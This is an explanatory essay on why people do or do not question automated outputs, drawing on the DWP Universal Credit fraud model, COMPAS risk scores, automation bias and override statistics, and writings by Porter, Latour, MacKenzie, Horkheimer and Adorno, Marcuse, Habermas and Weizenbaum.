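# How algorithmic outputs shape people's ability and willingness to question them

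## What it means to question an automated output

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers now use computer systems to help make many decisions about people. A system's *output* may be a score, flag, ranking, recommendation or written answer. An *operator* receives the output at work and can accept it or decide against it, which is called an *override*. The *affected person* is whoever the decision is about. Outputs tend to look finished and impartial, but some are wrong, so it matters whether people can question them and whether they do.

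In Britain, for example, people who claim Universal Credit, a benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to estimate how likely a request is to be fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. Suppose the model flags a request from a 60-year-old woman who has told the truth. The flag now affects both her, as the applicant, and the employee who must decide on her request.

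### Doubting, contesting and revising

The caseworker *doubts* the flag if he treats it as possibly wrong and looks for evidence that could settle the question. The claimant *contests* the decision if she challenges it before someone with the power to change it. *Revising* means changing the decision, the data behind it or the model.

Any of these can happen without the others. A caseworker can doubt a flag and refuse payment anyway, because the queue is long or his manager prefers caution. A claimant can contest a refusal with no opinion about the model. A successful challenge may also gain her little. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, describe how a merits review in Australian administrative law can make a fresh decision, while a court on judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful and can at most send the case back to the original decision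 maker. That official may then lawfully reach the same answer again.

An automated system can also be revised without anyone contesting its outputs. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared age groups over a year of requests. The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65 as people aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group once referred. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and committed to retraining it. The finding came from statistics rather than an appeal, and retraining does not help older people whose requests DWP has already refused.

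Writers disagree somewhat about how far individual challenges lead to wider repair. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. Lyons and her co-authors suggest that audits may be better at finding such errors, because a fault such as bias may not show in any single case. The age pattern at DWP fits their view, because no claimant could have seen it from her own file.

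### Ability and willingness

Questioning an automated output takes both ability and willingness, and a person can have one without the other. Ability depends on having information about how the output was produced, the skill to assess it, time, standing to object and a way to appeal. Willingness depends on how far people trust the system, how much effort a check would take, whether they fear blame, and whether they believe a challenge could succeed.

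The school district in Houston, Texas, used a statistical system called EVAAS to rate teachers and in some cases to end their contracts. Teachers were willing to question their scores but could not check them, because the company that designed EVAAS treated its source code and method as trade secrets. Lyons and colleagues recount that twelve teachers and their union went to court and successfully argued that this lack of information violated the teachers' right to due process.

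People who have the formal power to override an automated output at any time may still be unwilling to question it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding one that later proves right. They may also feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data.

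Being unable to question an output and being unwilling to do so often look the same from the outside. Lyons and her co-authors cite a survey of 519 social media users by the researcher Sarah Myers West, in which 245 did not appeal when a platform removed their content. Some did not know how to appeal, while others were unwilling because they expected no reply. A platform that only counts appeals could not tell these groups apart, and might assume that both were satisfied. For much the same reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases filed, and adds that fear of disadvantage also keeps people from objecting.

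*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing a system can reliably reduce risk only if they have four things: causal power (an action that would change the result), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and the remedy), self-control (the capacity to choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). The first three are roughly ability and the fourth is willingness.

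The line between ability and willingness is not perfectly sharp. Sterz and her co-authors treat attention as part of self-control, and give the example of a job supervising driverless vehicles so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. It is unclear whether that person is unable or unwilling to keep watch. Expectations also blur the line. A claimant who does not appeal because she expects to lose may be right, and in that case encouraging her to speak up is the wrong remedy.

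DWP's arrangement is unusual because caseworkers are not told when the model has made a referral. They see no risk rating, and DWP mixes in requests from a control group. The department presents this as a safeguard against bias, and it is a real one, since caseworkers cannot defer to a score they have not seen. But it also prevents them from questioning the model, or noticing that it keeps sending them older people who turn out to be honest, even though they can still doubt whether a particular claimant is a fraudster.

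The claimant can appeal, but she has very little information. A public transparency record, also titled DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, confirms that she would use the standard appeal process, as there is no separate one for the model. The record withholds the model's architecture and the datasets behind it. DWP's privacy policy mentions artificial intelligence as one way of processing claimants' data, but it does not tell this woman that a model picked out her request. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, says that to exercise their rights, people need to know when a tool has played a part in a decision about them.

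### Who does the questioning

Operators and affected people see outputs one case at a time. Only an operator can act before the decision takes effect. An affected person usually learns of it afterwards, but often knows facts about her own life that are not in any file.

Courts act only when somebody brings a case. They can compel an organisation to explain itself and rule on the process as well as the result, as the Houston teachers found.

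The public questions systems more than individual decisions, and does so through journalists, campaigners, watchdogs and elected representatives. This can be slow. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes how the campaign group and a coalition of disabled people in Manchester spent three years finding out how a DWP fraud algorithm worked. Official bodies get more access. IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, drew on data that DWP shared, partly during a site visit, and was assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the advances model. In July 2026, MPs obtained a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness, which accompanies the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

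People also disagree about what contesting is for. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed public submissions on a discussion paper about AI and found no consensus. Some submissions treated the chance to contest a decision as an end in itself, and others as a means to something else. An appeal process that almost never changes a decision is either unnecessary or broken if its purpose is to correct errors, but if contesting is an end in itself, the hearing has worth even when the original decision stands.

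### The basic terms

Most terms for how people treat outputs are about operators. The examples are set in an imaginary benefits office that, unlike DWP, shows its caseworkers the flag.

*Automation bias* means following an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the output. For example, a caseworker might refuse payment because a system flagged the claimant, passing over a bank statement that clears them. Experiments have found this bias in trained professionals. In one study cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read mammograms significantly less accurately when the AI suggestion was wrong.

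*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, after six quiet months a supervisor stops checking samples of the requests that the model passed, although she knows it misses some frauds. Light checking is sensible, however, when a system is very reliable and does trivial work.

These habits lead to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output, as when the caseworker refuses an honest claimant because of the flag. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when he pays a claim supported by a forged tenancy agreement that he would have spotted if he had been looking.

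*Algorithm aversion* means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and *algorithm appreciation* means giving it more. A doctor shows aversion if she discounts a computer's estimate that she would have accepted from a colleague. An investor shows appreciation if he follows a forecast more closely after learning that software produced it. The terms don't indicate whether the advice was good, so appreciation can be justified, and aversion can protect someone from a bad system.

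*Appropriate reliance* means following automated outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. For example, a caseworker reviewing requests flagged for fraud would refuse the fraudulent ones and pay the honest ones. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones.

*Opacity* means that a person cannot find out how an output was produced, which may be due to secrecy, lack of skill or the complexity of the model. For the woman whose request DWP flagged, the cause is secrecy. Trendall counted 17 fields that DWP had redacted from the transparency record, under an exemption meant to protect the prevention and detection of crime.

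### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing by itself

Without further facts, the share of automated outputs that operators accept cannot show whether they are exercising judgment or rubber-stamping. Organisations often have only this figure to support the first claim, and critics of automation use it to support the second.

An operator might accept 95 of 100 automated outputs and override 5, when 90 of the outputs are right and 10 are wrong. If each case has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right decision. The five overrides could all be correct or all be mistaken.

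| | All 5 overrides correct | All 5 overrides mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90 | 85 |
| Right outputs overridden | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 5 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Right final decisions | 95 | 85 |

The system alone would have made 90 right decisions, so one operator with a 95% acceptance rate improves on it by five decisions, while another with the same rate makes it worse by five. If *k* of the five overrides are correct, the number of right final decisions is 85 + 2*k*, so the operator does better than the system alone only when at least three are correct. Someone who overrode five cases at random would correct an average of 0.5 wrong outputs and end with about 86 right decisions.

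A higher override rate can accompany better or worse decisions. If ten of 100 outputs are wrong, an operator who overrides ten may have corrected every error, for 100 right decisions, or may have overridden ten correct outputs, for 80. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) therefore treats override accuracy, the share of overrides that were correct, as a separate measure from the override rate.

Researchers have been slow to settle on better measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers on the subject. Eight of them reported how often people agreed with the AI, a figure which, the review notes, does not show whether the reliance was appropriate. Even the table above leaves something out, because a person who accepts a wrong output may have yielded to it or may have made the same mistake independently. To tell these apart, most of the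 experiments ask for a person's own answer first, then show the advice and allow a change of mind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures that use both answers:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

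Suppose the better operator in the table had the right first answer in eight of the ten cases where the output was wrong. She kept that answer in five cases and accepted the output in three, so her relative self-reliance is 5/8, or about 63%. In the other two cases, she and the system made the same mistake, so more confidence in her own judgment would not have helped.

This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which outputs were right. Experimenters know because they choose the cases, but an office often doesn't. DWP counts a referral as correct if a caseworker then refuses payment, so it judges the model's accuracy by whether the caseworker agrees with it. This test is better than it sounds because caseworkers aren't told the score, so they are at least not deferring to it. But a caseworker can still refuse an honest person for an unrelated reason, such as a missing document. If that happened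 to the 60-year-old, the statistics would count the refusal as a success for the model.

### Three research traditions

Three bodies of research bear on these questions, each with a different focus. Human factors researchers, whose field grew out of work on cockpits and control rooms, study when operators notice a system's errors and how design, workload and reliability affect this. Their evidence comes from experiments, simulations and accident reports. Scholars in science and technology studies ask how a calculated result comes to count as objective, for instance through the ideal of *mechanical objectivity*, which holds that results should come from fixed procedure without personal judgment. They rely on archives, interviews and long observation of people at work. Critical theorists, who work in a tradition of social philosophy, ask whose interests calculation serves and which doubts a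 society makes hard to voice or even to think. They argue from history, conceptual analysis and contradictions between what institutions promise and what they do. To count a caseworker's errors, an experimenter needs a known right answer, and a sociologist would want to know who decided what that answer was.

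## How calculated results come to be treated as objective

A calculated result looks impartial partly because nobody seems to have decided it. *Objectivity* (2007), by the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, traces this way of thinking through scientific atlases, the books of pictures from which botanists, anatomists and others learned what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers thought it was their job to improve on what they saw. A botanist would study many specimens of a plant and then have an artist draw an ideal one, without flaws such as insect bites. By the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists had come to regard such improvements as a fault. They wanted images made by a camera or a tracing instrument with as little human interference as possible, even if the images were blurred. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity.

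One of their examples is the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent almost twenty years drawing the splashes that drops of liquid make when they hit a surface. He lit each splash with a brief flash and sketched the image left in his eye, and his published drawings were symmetrical. In 1894 he managed to photograph the splashes, and they were lopsided. Worthington realised that he had been seeing irregular splashes and dismissing them as accidents.

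The camera did correct Worthington, so mechanical objectivity is not just a pretense. But he still made some of the decisions himself, such as which liquid to drop and when to take the picture. Daston and Galison also describe a later ideal, trained judgment, which spread in the twentieth century as readers of X-rays and brain-wave recordings argued that an untouched image was of little use without an expert to interpret it.

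### Why officials adopt rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials usually adopt strict quantitative rules because of outside pressure, rather than because numbers are accurate or make them powerful. They do so when other people distrust their judgment and they are too weak to insist on it. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

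His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the benefits of a federal flood project to exceed its costs, and at first the Corps had a lot of freedom in calculating both. Its powerful opponents included railways and electricity companies, which disliked competition from federal waterways and dams, and other agencies that wanted to build on the same rivers. In the 1940s both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which supplied water to farms, wanted to dam the Kings River in California. They disagreed over how much of the benefit was flood control and how much was irrigation, which affected who would build the dam and what farmers would pay.

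Opponents could attack any method of counting that seemed like a matter of opinion, so the agencies looked for common rules. By 1950 an interagency committee had published a standard manual for comparing costs and benefits. Porter contrasts the Corps with the French state engineers, who came from elite schools and had secure positions. The French engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but could still use their own judgment.

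If Porter is right, an office's decision to adopt a scoring rule is poor evidence that the rule is accurate. A rule can protect officials from accusations of favouritism even if it is inaccurate.

### Black boxes, algorithmic authority and enchantment

Once people accept a calculation, they usually stop examining how it works. The French sociologist Bruno Latour called this *black-boxing*. When a machine works or a fact seems settled, people focus on its inputs and outputs and forget how complicated the process between them is.

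Latour's *Science in Action* (1987) follows an imaginary sceptic who doubts a claim in a scientific paper. He looks up the papers it cites, and they cite more papers. He visits the laboratory, where a professor shows him a tracing from an instrument attached to a piece of guinea-pig gut. If he still isn't satisfied, he has to question the instrument, then the science behind it, and in the end he needs a laboratory of his own. Most people would give up long before that. They may be right to, because the claim may be true, but a false claim would be just as hard to challenge.

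Black-boxing doesn't require opacity. People can black-box a formula that anyone could look up, simply because it seems to work and they are busy.

The writer Clay Shirky used the phrase *algorithmic authority* for the trust people place in an automated process when no identifiable person vouches for the result. In *The Relevance of Algorithms*, an essay on the site Culture Digitally, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie examined how companies encourage such trust. One feature of public algorithms that he considers politically important is the "promise of algorithmic objectivity", in which a provider presents the technical character of its system as an assurance of impartiality.

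Alcala's *So Who Edits Google?* (2014) uses Gillespie's argument to compare Google with the *New York Times*, which had just launched a news feed with the promise that editors, not algorithms, would choose the stories. The newspaper asked readers to trust trained people whose names they could find, while Google asked users to trust a process without such people and promised that nobody could buy a better ranking. Even if Google kept that promise, its engineers still had to choose the more than 200 signals they used to judge which pages were important. Alcala points out that the people who make those judgments aren't listed on a masthead, so a reader who objects doesn't know whom to argue with.

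The builders of newer systems may not know why a system produced a particular result. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's view that modern people had stopped believing in mysterious forces because they assumed that calculation could in principle master everything. Deep learning, which finds patterns in large datasets through many layers of computation, is calculation of this kind, yet leading researchers have described it as "magic", "alchemy" and a "black art". Campolo and Crawford use the term *enchanted determinism* for talk that treats a system as both beyond explanation and reliably accurate about people.

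One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained a system to guess sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. It was correct for 81% of men and 71% of women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges recruited online. Wang and Kosinski could not say exactly why the system did better, and suggested that faces contain more information about sexuality than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figure took the place of an explanation. The study also compared the system with only one group of online workers, which tells us little about how well people in general can do.

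Admitting that nobody understands a system should make people more doubtful, and sometimes it probably does. Campolo and Crawford studied what researchers, reporters and companies said, so their evidence shows that this language exists but not how many people it discourages from objecting. Thomasen and Kellen (2025) add in *Smoke & Mirrors* that claims of magic are used strategically to avoid legal and moral responsibility, but this is a claim about motive, which is harder to establish.

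### From a police record to a COMPAS score

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that American courts, prisons and probation offices use to estimate, among other things, how likely someone is to commit another crime. It is much easier to understand than deep learning. Northpointe, its developer, published a manual, *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), which cites research that found "objective statistical assessments" superior to human judgment. The manual also explains how Northpointe turns a person's record into a score, and people make choices at every stage.

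COMPAS scores are based on police and court records and defendants' answers to a questionnaire. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered it when they were booked into jail, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The scale for criminal involvement depends mainly on how many times someone has been arrested and convicted. But these counts don't directly measure how many crimes a person has committed. A man who sells drugs on a heavily patrolled street corner is likely to have a longer record than one who sells the same amount from his flat.

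Northpointe then had to decide what to predict. For the general recidivism scale, it chose any new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) describes a different scale, for the likelihood of arrest for a violent felony within three years. A man who is likely to be caught shoplifting could reasonably score high on the first scale and low on the second.

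Next come the factors and their weights. The guide gives this formula for the risk of violent reoffending, here with the weights numbered:

Risk = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × problems with work and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

Northpointe set the weights from statistical relationships in its own study data, but people chose which factors to try and which to keep. Northpointe left out the current offence after finding that it did not help predict violence in general. The guide describes an imaginary 51-year-old, first arrested at 33, whose history of violence is in the top tenth. His risk score is 3 out of 10, because his age counts heavily in his favour. If he were 25 and had been first arrested at 16, he would score 8 with the same history.

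The formula produces a raw number that would mean little to a judge, so the software converts it into a *decile*, a rank from 1 to 10 against a comparison group. Someone with a 4 scores higher than about 30% of that group and lower than about 60%. An agency can choose a comparison group of men or women from prison, jail or probation, or a mixture. According to *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report from Wisconsin's corrections department, the standard mixture consists of 7,381 assessments from 2004 and 2005, covering probationers from New York, jail inmates from Michigan and Ohio, prisoners from Georgia, and people in prison or on parole from Wyoming and California.

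Wisconsin, whose Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in *State v. Loomis*, found that this comparison group was a poor match for its offenders. Those under supervision in the community scored lower than the mixed group, and prisoners scored higher. The report recommended comparing Wisconsin's offenders with other Wisconsin offenders instead. Changing the comparison group can change a person's decile even when nothing about the person has changed.

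Finally, someone has to put the deciles into words. For the recidivism scales, Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Using the guide's figures for the mixed group, five people with these raw scores for general recidivism would come out as follows:

| Raw score | Decile | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 1 | Low |
| −0.5 | 4 | Low |
| −0.3 | 5 | Medium |
| 0.3 | 8 | High |
| 1.8 | 10 | High |

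The people at −2.5 and −0.5 are both labeled low risk, although their scores are two points apart. The person at −0.3 scored only 0.2 points higher than the person at −0.5 but is labeled medium risk. If everyone in the comparison group had scored a quarter of a point lower, the person at −0.5 would have a decile of 5 and also be labeled medium risk.

People choose where the boundaries between categories fall. On COMPAS's substance abuse scale, a decile of 5 already counts as "highly probable". For male federal prisoners, the Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism* starts high general risk at 44 points, while its *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* starts it at 55. The points given for each item may have changed too, so this difference doesn't prove that anyone moved between categories.

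"Low" also describes a person's rank relative to others. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) justifies the word on the ground that scores of 1 to 4 are clearly below average. Finding out how often people in each band are rearrested requires following them over time. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services did this for people on probation and found that 16.9% of the low-risk group, 32.7% of the medium group and 53.8% of the high group were rearrested. The scores are clearly informative, since a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not about 71% of the time. But nearly half of the people rated "high" were not rearrested.

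None of these choices is visible in the result. A sample sheet from Northpointe shows each risk as a bar on a scale from 1 to 10, under the headings Low, Medium and High. A judge who sees a bar reach 8 cannot tell whether the records counted arrests or convictions, what the system was predicting and over what period, who was in the comparison group, or why high risk starts at 8 rather than 9. Much of this is in the manual, which does not come with the score.

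The manual also includes caveats that the bar does not show. It says COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases because of circumstances "which the computer is not sensitive to".

### Who doubts a system most

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that officials who relied on the missiles, but had not produced the official accuracy figures, were the most certain of them. Engineers who worked on the guidance systems knew how many assumptions lay behind the figures, and had some doubts. Outsiders and opponents also had doubts. Supporters of bomber aircraft, for example, argued that test flights over the Pacific could not show how a missile would perform over the North Pole. Doubt plotted against distance from the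 work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the *certainty trough*.

Parts of this fit algorithmic systems well. The deep learning researchers quoted by Campolo and Crawford admitted that they did not understand the systems they had built. The Houston teachers, who could not see how the district's software had rated them, doubted their scores enough to go to court. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes a simplistic way of reading its charts as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good", which suggests that Northpointe knew some staff who used the software took the bars at face value.

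MacKenzie's scheme, in which builders doubt their systems most, fits other evidence less well. Builders also sell their systems, and their marketing may leave out the engineers' doubts. The same guide rejects an outside study that concluded COMPAS's accuracy varied widely between ethnic groups. The objection was sound, because the study's white subsample included only one person who had reoffended, but here the builder was defending its product. *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen's study of climate modellers, found that some were less critical of their models than the scheme would predict, and that scientists who worked with weather observations were sometimes better placed to see the faults.

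Operators of scoring systems can resemble those weather scientists, because they deal with individual cases. The guide has a section on "counter-intuitive predictions" for probation officers whose own view of an offender conflicts with the score. A manager who bought the system and sees only monthly totals has fewer occasions to doubt it, so the trough may well be deeper among managers than among caseworkers. People who are shut out of a system can doubt it only if they know it exists, and the Universal Credit claimant whose request a model flagged does not know about the model.

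This evidence comes from different systems and different kinds of source. A proper test would survey the people who build, operate and are affected by a single system about how sure they are of its results, and then check who was right. Without that check, the trough describes how certain each group feels, but it doesn't show whose certainty is justified.

### Whether people see algorithms as objective

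Companies can present algorithms as objective without persuading the public. Scholars often say that society treats algorithms as objective, and Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Regimes*, write of "powerful discourses" that present them as the key to objective knowledge. *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, a Pew Research Center report, found more division among American adults in 2018: 58% said that computer programs would always reflect some human bias, while 40% thought programs could make decisions without it. The survey is now old, but its results make it hard to believe that nearly everyone considers algorithms neutral.

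Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, studied which people are more inclined to defer to algorithms. An *epistemic authority* is a source that someone accepts as knowing better, as most patients accept a doctor. Milella and Cabitza call the tendency to treat algorithms this way *algority*. They asked 610 people in Italy about their trust in automation, their belief that automated systems perform perfectly and their attitudes towards authority. They also asked whether people would prefer AI, humans or a combination of the two to make various decisions.

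People who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to defer to AI. Trust correlated most strongly with willingness to see AI replace experts, at 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.18 for judging criminal cases and 0.16 for assessing creditworthiness.

When the researchers split people into higher-trust and lower-trust groups, the groups differed on criminal judgments, job interviews, romantic matches and driving routes, but not significantly on credit assessments or predictions about finding work. People who cared more about traditional authority were a little less keen on AI judging criminal cases (correlation −0.11), the only decision where that attitude mattered. The abstract emphasizes deference in "high-stakes scenarios", but the researchers conclude that the effects are too small to suggest much difference in practice.

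The sample also limits the study. Recruitment began with computer science students and spread through their contacts, and more than 60% of respondents were under 26. They answered hypothetical questions between late 2022 and early 2024, when chatbots were new to most people. Correlations of this kind can show which people are more deferential than others, but they don't measure how many people regard AI as an authority.

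People's stated trust may also be a poor guide to what they do. *People trust human nurses more than AI*, a PsyPost article, reports a survey experiment in which 1,502 American adults read fictional conversations about health and trusted the human nurses more. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, likewise found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy on everyday moral dilemmas, yet AI advice changed their minds just as much. Someone can think a computer is biased and still follow its advice, so experiments on algorithm appreciation measure what people do with advice as well as what they say about it.

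### When a rule is easier to challenge than a hunch

A fixed rule can still be easier to question than a judge's hunch. Although a COMPAS score doesn't show the choices that went into it, a judge's reasons may not be recorded anywhere. A judge who dislikes a young man's manner doesn't have to say so, and may not realize it. With a fixed rule, a lawyer can at least ask whether age should count, whether the arrests belong to the right person and whether the comparison group makes sense.

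Porter's history partly supports this. The Corps adopted its rules because opponents were attacking its judgment, and the rules then gave those opponents particular benefits and prices to dispute. Consistent scoring also makes outputs easier to check. ProPublica compared predictions for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County with what happened over two years, and reported that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. The same comparison would be very difficult for hunches, which nobody records as numbers.

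The reply works only as far as people can inspect the rule. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* names the five factors in the violence score and shows whether each one raises or lowers it, but prints every weight as the letter *w*. A defendant can find out that his youth raised his score, but not by how much, and he cannot recalculate the score to check for a mistake. With machine learning, there may be no readable rule to publish. As Jarke and colleagues explain, programmers specify how the system should learn from data, and the system infers the rule.

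A rule can also be harder to change than a person's mind. A defendant might persuade a sceptical judge that he has changed since his first arrest at 16, but the arrest will keep counting towards his score until someone revises the formula or a staff member overrides the result. Under Northpointe's guide, staff must record a reason for each override, for their supervisors to monitor, but they don't have to give a reason when they agree with the score.

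## Critical theory on calculation and doubt

When staff must justify overriding an algorithm but not agreeing with it, calculation has replaced judgment as the normal way to settle a question. Critical theorists ask how people came to accept this, and whether they still have the concepts they would need to object. The older writers had factories, surveys and government planning in mind, so some of their arguments apply to automated outputs better than others.

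### Calculation as its own judge

The German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in American exile during the Second World War. Its opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, is about what Horkheimer elsewhere called *instrumental reason*, which looks for the best means to a goal without asking whether the goal is a good one. In their view, this kind of reasoning began as a liberation from myth and fear, and then became a new authority. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

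1. People who want to control the world need to compare things, so they reduce different things to quantities.
2. As this succeeds, they come to distrust whatever they cannot count or use.
3. Anyone who objects must either put the objection in countable terms, which concedes the method, or put it in other terms, which makes it suspect.
4. Calculation therefore decides which objections to calculation deserve a hearing.

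They write that "the trial is prejudged". Their example is algebra, where turning the unknown into a term in an equation makes it seem familiar before anyone has worked out its value.

Suppose a claimant has changed address three times in a year to escape a violent partner. A fraud model may count the moves against her, and the database has no field for the reason. She can explain the moves only if somebody asks. Horkheimer and Adorno make a similar complaint when they say the impartiality of scientific language "deprived what was powerless of the strength to make itself ...".

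But numbers have also helped powerless people get their complaints heard. DWP's own statistics revealed the high referral rate for older claimants, and ProPublica needed thousands of COMPAS scores to compare errors for black and white defendants. Horkheimer and Adorno leave room for this kind of criticism. They recommend *determinate negation*, Hegel's term for finding what is false in a thing from its own features instead of rejecting it wholesale. Checking a department's promise of fairness against its own figures is arguably an example. It is harder to reconcile with their claim that any intellectual resistance only strengthens enlightenment.

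### Marcuse and the worker's wages

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Herbert Marcuse, who had worked with Horkheimer and Adorno, discussed a study of labour relations at the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory. The researchers found many of the workers' complaints too vague, so they rewrote them. For example, they changed "The washrooms are unsanitary" to a statement that a worker had found some dirt in a washbowl on a particular occasion. The company then campaigned against littering and spitting, and gave the washrooms a permanent attendant.

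Another worker, whom the researchers called B, said that the piece rates for his job were too low. An interviewer learned that B's wife was in hospital and that he was worried about the doctor's bills. The researchers concluded that his complaint was really about his own earnings, which did not cover those bills. Marcuse's argument about this is:

1. "Wages are too low" is a charge against a general state of affairs, whatever B had in mind when he made it.
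2. The researchers accepted only statements about particular circumstances, so they turned the charge into a statement about B.
3. The company could solve B's problem without changing anyone's wages.
4. The general charge therefore disappears, although nobody has answered it.

Marcuse admits that the method relieved real hardship. An appeals process for automated decisions could work the same way. A claimant might complain that an office treats older people as suspects. The form has a field for the missing document, so she sends in a bank statement and the office pays her. She is better off, but the records don't include her complaint about how the office treats older people.

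There is little evidence that people lose the terms in which to object. Marcuse predicts that B, a worker, will stop thinking wages are too low once someone has dealt with his bills, but does not test this. He also quotes a car worker who recognized that managers had started studying "human relations" because they couldn't stop the union on the picket line. The British students who protested against algorithmic exam grades in 2020 had no trouble making a general complaint.

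Marcuse is more convincing about the standards used to judge a system. He describes a study of the 1952 American election that rejected as unrealistic the idea that voters give their representatives clear instructions. The study instead defined a democratic election as one with vigorous competition between parties, much as American parties already competed, and then found a good deal of genuine consent. Marcuse objects that the study took its criteria from the system it was judging. DWP comes close to doing the same when it counts a fraud referral as correct because one of its own caseworkers refused payment.

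He also thought that official language could control people without convincing them: "people don't believe it, or don't care, and yet act accordingly". That fits the experiment on moral advice, in which people trusted AI less but followed its advice just as much.

### Political questions treated as technical ones

Jürgen Habermas, a younger philosopher in the same tradition, makes a narrower argument in his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". He separates technical questions, about how to reach a given goal, from practical ones, about which goals people should pursue and how they want to live together. He argues that modern governments increasingly see their job as keeping the economy stable and preventing crises, and that they treat these tasks as technical problems, which experts can solve without public debate. As a result, he concludes, citizens come to seem unnecessary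 even when the question is a practical one.

Habermas accepted calculation in its proper place, unlike Marcuse, who suspected that domination was built into modern technology and hoped for a different kind of science. Suhrkamp, Habermas's publisher, describes the aim of his *Technology and Science as »Ideology«* as bringing technical control "back under the consensus of acting and negotiating citizens".

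Technical questions are not always easy to separate from questions about what a technology should do. Before COMPAS could perform the seemingly technical task of predicting rearrest, Northpointe had to decide which offences it should predict. This is a good reason to want the kind of critical theory that Oraldi (2023) calls for in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, one that goes beyond instrumentalism, the view that technology is a neutral means to whatever ends people choose.

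### What computers ought not to decide

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepts for the sake of argument that computers might be able to make almost any decision. But he argues that some decisions require wisdom and compassion, which people acquire by living human lives. Because computers do not live such lives, he concludes that people should not give them those decisions, however well they calculate. *What computers shouldn’t do*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield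 planning among his examples.

Weizenbaum also worried that many programmers may patch a large program over the years until none of them understands the whole, and then nobody can explain a result to someone who doubts it. He recounts how, during the secret American bombing of Cambodia, people used the Pentagon's computers to turn genuine strike reports into false ones. Senior officials with access to the secret printouts believed the false reports, which were more believable because they came from a computer.

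Weizenbaum had trouble saying where the limits should be. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes two of his tests for research that scientists should reject: whether the idea ought to disgust every civilised person, and whether it would have irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. Downes finds this part of the argument weaker, understandably, since Weizenbaum's example of dangerous side effects was automatic speech recognition, which millions of people now use on their phones. Still, his fear that it would make eavesdropping on telephone calls much cheaper was reasonable.

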